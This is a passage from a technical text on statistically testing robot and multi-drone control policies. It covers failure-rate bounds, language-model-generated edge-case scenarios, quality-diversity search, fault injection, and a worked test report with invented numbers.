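The further training more than halved the upper bound on the violation rate in both tasks and did better than ordinary training. But the resulting bounds of 18 and 15 percent are still thousands of times too high for a target of one in 100,000. They are also averages over several seeds, so they do not guarantee anything about a particular policy.

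Simple counting can give a narrower range for the overall rate. If 100 of 1,000 random episodes contained a violation, a standard calculation at similar confidence would put the rate between about 7 and 13 percent. But the more complicated method also indicates which states are doubtful, and so what to train on next.

### Edge cases written by language models

In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) search for failures without a predictor. Their robot had to visit numbered tiles in order while avoiding obstacles, and its training curriculum increased the number of tiles from two to 20. To test the robot, one language model writes a layout, a second criticises it, and the first revises it. The simulator then runs the layout 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, has more than 24 collisions or reaches fewer than three-quarters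 of the tiles, the first model writes a similar layout. Otherwise it writes a different one.

Hodge and colleagues compared 512 layouts generated by language models with 512 from each of two random generators. The language models' layouts led to more collisions and fewer successes. However, they usually contained the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random ones varied both numbers. Without a comparison against random layouts with as many obstacles and tiles, it is unclear how much the language models' choice of positions contributed to the extra failures.

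The method also describes each layout in words, which makes the failures easier to group. Two of the three worst layouts had dense obstacles near the starting point. In one of them, the robot collided 144 times in 50 runs, yet only seven runs ended in a timeout or a wrong tile. The other 43 counted as successes, because a collision does not end a run. Hodge and colleagues present such findings as evidence for a safety case, linking each layout to the weakness it exposed. They have no measure of how much of the range of layouts their tests covered, and they tested only one robot, among obstacles that do not move by themselves.

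### Tests for several agents

With several drones, the test also has to vary the layout, the team and the partners. Changing these one at a time shows which one causes the failures, and changing them together can reveal failures that depend on a combination. Held-out layouts should include new arrangements, such as a merge just before a narrow gap, as well as new positions for familiar obstacles. Tests should add agents until performance breaks down, as it did when the number of racing drones on the track rose from four to eight.

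To test a policy with unfamiliar partners, a tester can search over layouts and partner behaviour together. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, did this for robots that share control with a person. They used quality diversity search, which sorts scenarios into cells by chosen features, such as how erratically the partner acts, and keeps the worst case it finds in each cell. This method searched the scenarios more effectively than random sampling. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) reports that such a search found arrangements of objects that caused failures even when the simulated person acted almost perfectly.

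*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) applies the same kind of search to trained multi-agent policies. It also cites an attack on KataGo, a leading Go program. Despite its high average performance, KataGo lost more than 97 percent of games to unusual opponents trained to exploit its weaknesses.

The last test checks how the team performs when one agent breaks down. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) makes one agent malfunction at random steps and follow a corrupted policy. In the easy setting the same agent always malfunctions, and in the hard setting the faults in testing differ from those in training. The paper reports the win rate separately for episodes that contain a malfunction, which matters because rare faults have little effect on the overall rate. If 2 percent of episodes have a fault, and a team succeeds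 in 50 percent of those and 99 percent of the rest, its overall success rate is still about 98 percent.

The type of fault also matters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026), drones drop out permanently at random while the rest continue. Changing the probability of dropping out during the test had little effect on success or completion time. But losing a drone this way leaves a smaller team of a size the policy was trained on. A drone that stops mid-crossing still obstructs the others, and one that keeps flying without responding is worse.

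### A worked test report

A test report should give average performance and failure rate separately. In Song's simulated moon landing, two methods earned almost the same average reward (272.8 and 272.3), but one failed in 0.6 percent of episodes and the other in 4.3 percent.

The following report uses invented numbers for the four-drone crossing. The designer trained five policies with the same curriculum from different seeds and, before any testing, picked the first for use. An episode succeeds if every working drone arrives on time and no two drones come too close. The requirement is at most one unsafe episode in 1,000.

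| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average success | 97.1% of 10,000 new episodes from the target distribution |
| Failure rate | 6 in 10,000, or 0.06%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.12% |
| Worst scenario type | One drone stops in mid-air: 30 failures in 1,000, or 3.0%, with a 99% upper bound of 4.5% |
| Spread over five seeds | Success 96.8–97.4%, failure rate 0.03–0.41% |
| Targeted search | 18 failures in 50 runs, listed separately and left out of the failure rate |

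The worst type comes from a separate test with 1,000 episodes of each of five types:

| Scenario type | Share of real flights | Failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones, crossing | 40% | 0 |
| Two drones, head-on | 34% | 0 |
| Four drones | 24% | 1 |
| Four drones, one never yields | 1% | 4 |
| Four drones, one stops in mid-air | 1% | 30 |

The bound for the worst type uses 99 percent confidence because the designer picked that type from the five after seeing the results. Averaging the five types' failure rates, weighted by each type's share of real flights, gives 0.058 percent, which agrees with the main test. Stopped drones appear in 1 percent of flights but cause about half of the failures.

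The policy does not meet the requirement because the upper bound on its failure rate is not below 0.1 percent, even though the observed rate is. A new test with 12 failures in 20,000 episodes would bring the bound just below 0.1 percent, but the policy would still fail in about 3 percent of the episodes in which a drone stops.

The seeds differ far more in failure rate than in success, so the first policy's result is a poor guide to what another run of the same curriculum would produce. If the designer retrains the policy to deal with stopped drones, they need to test the new version on 10,000 new episodes and repeat all five scenario types in case retraining has made it worse at one. Three or fewer failures would put the upper bound on its failure rate below 0.08 percent.
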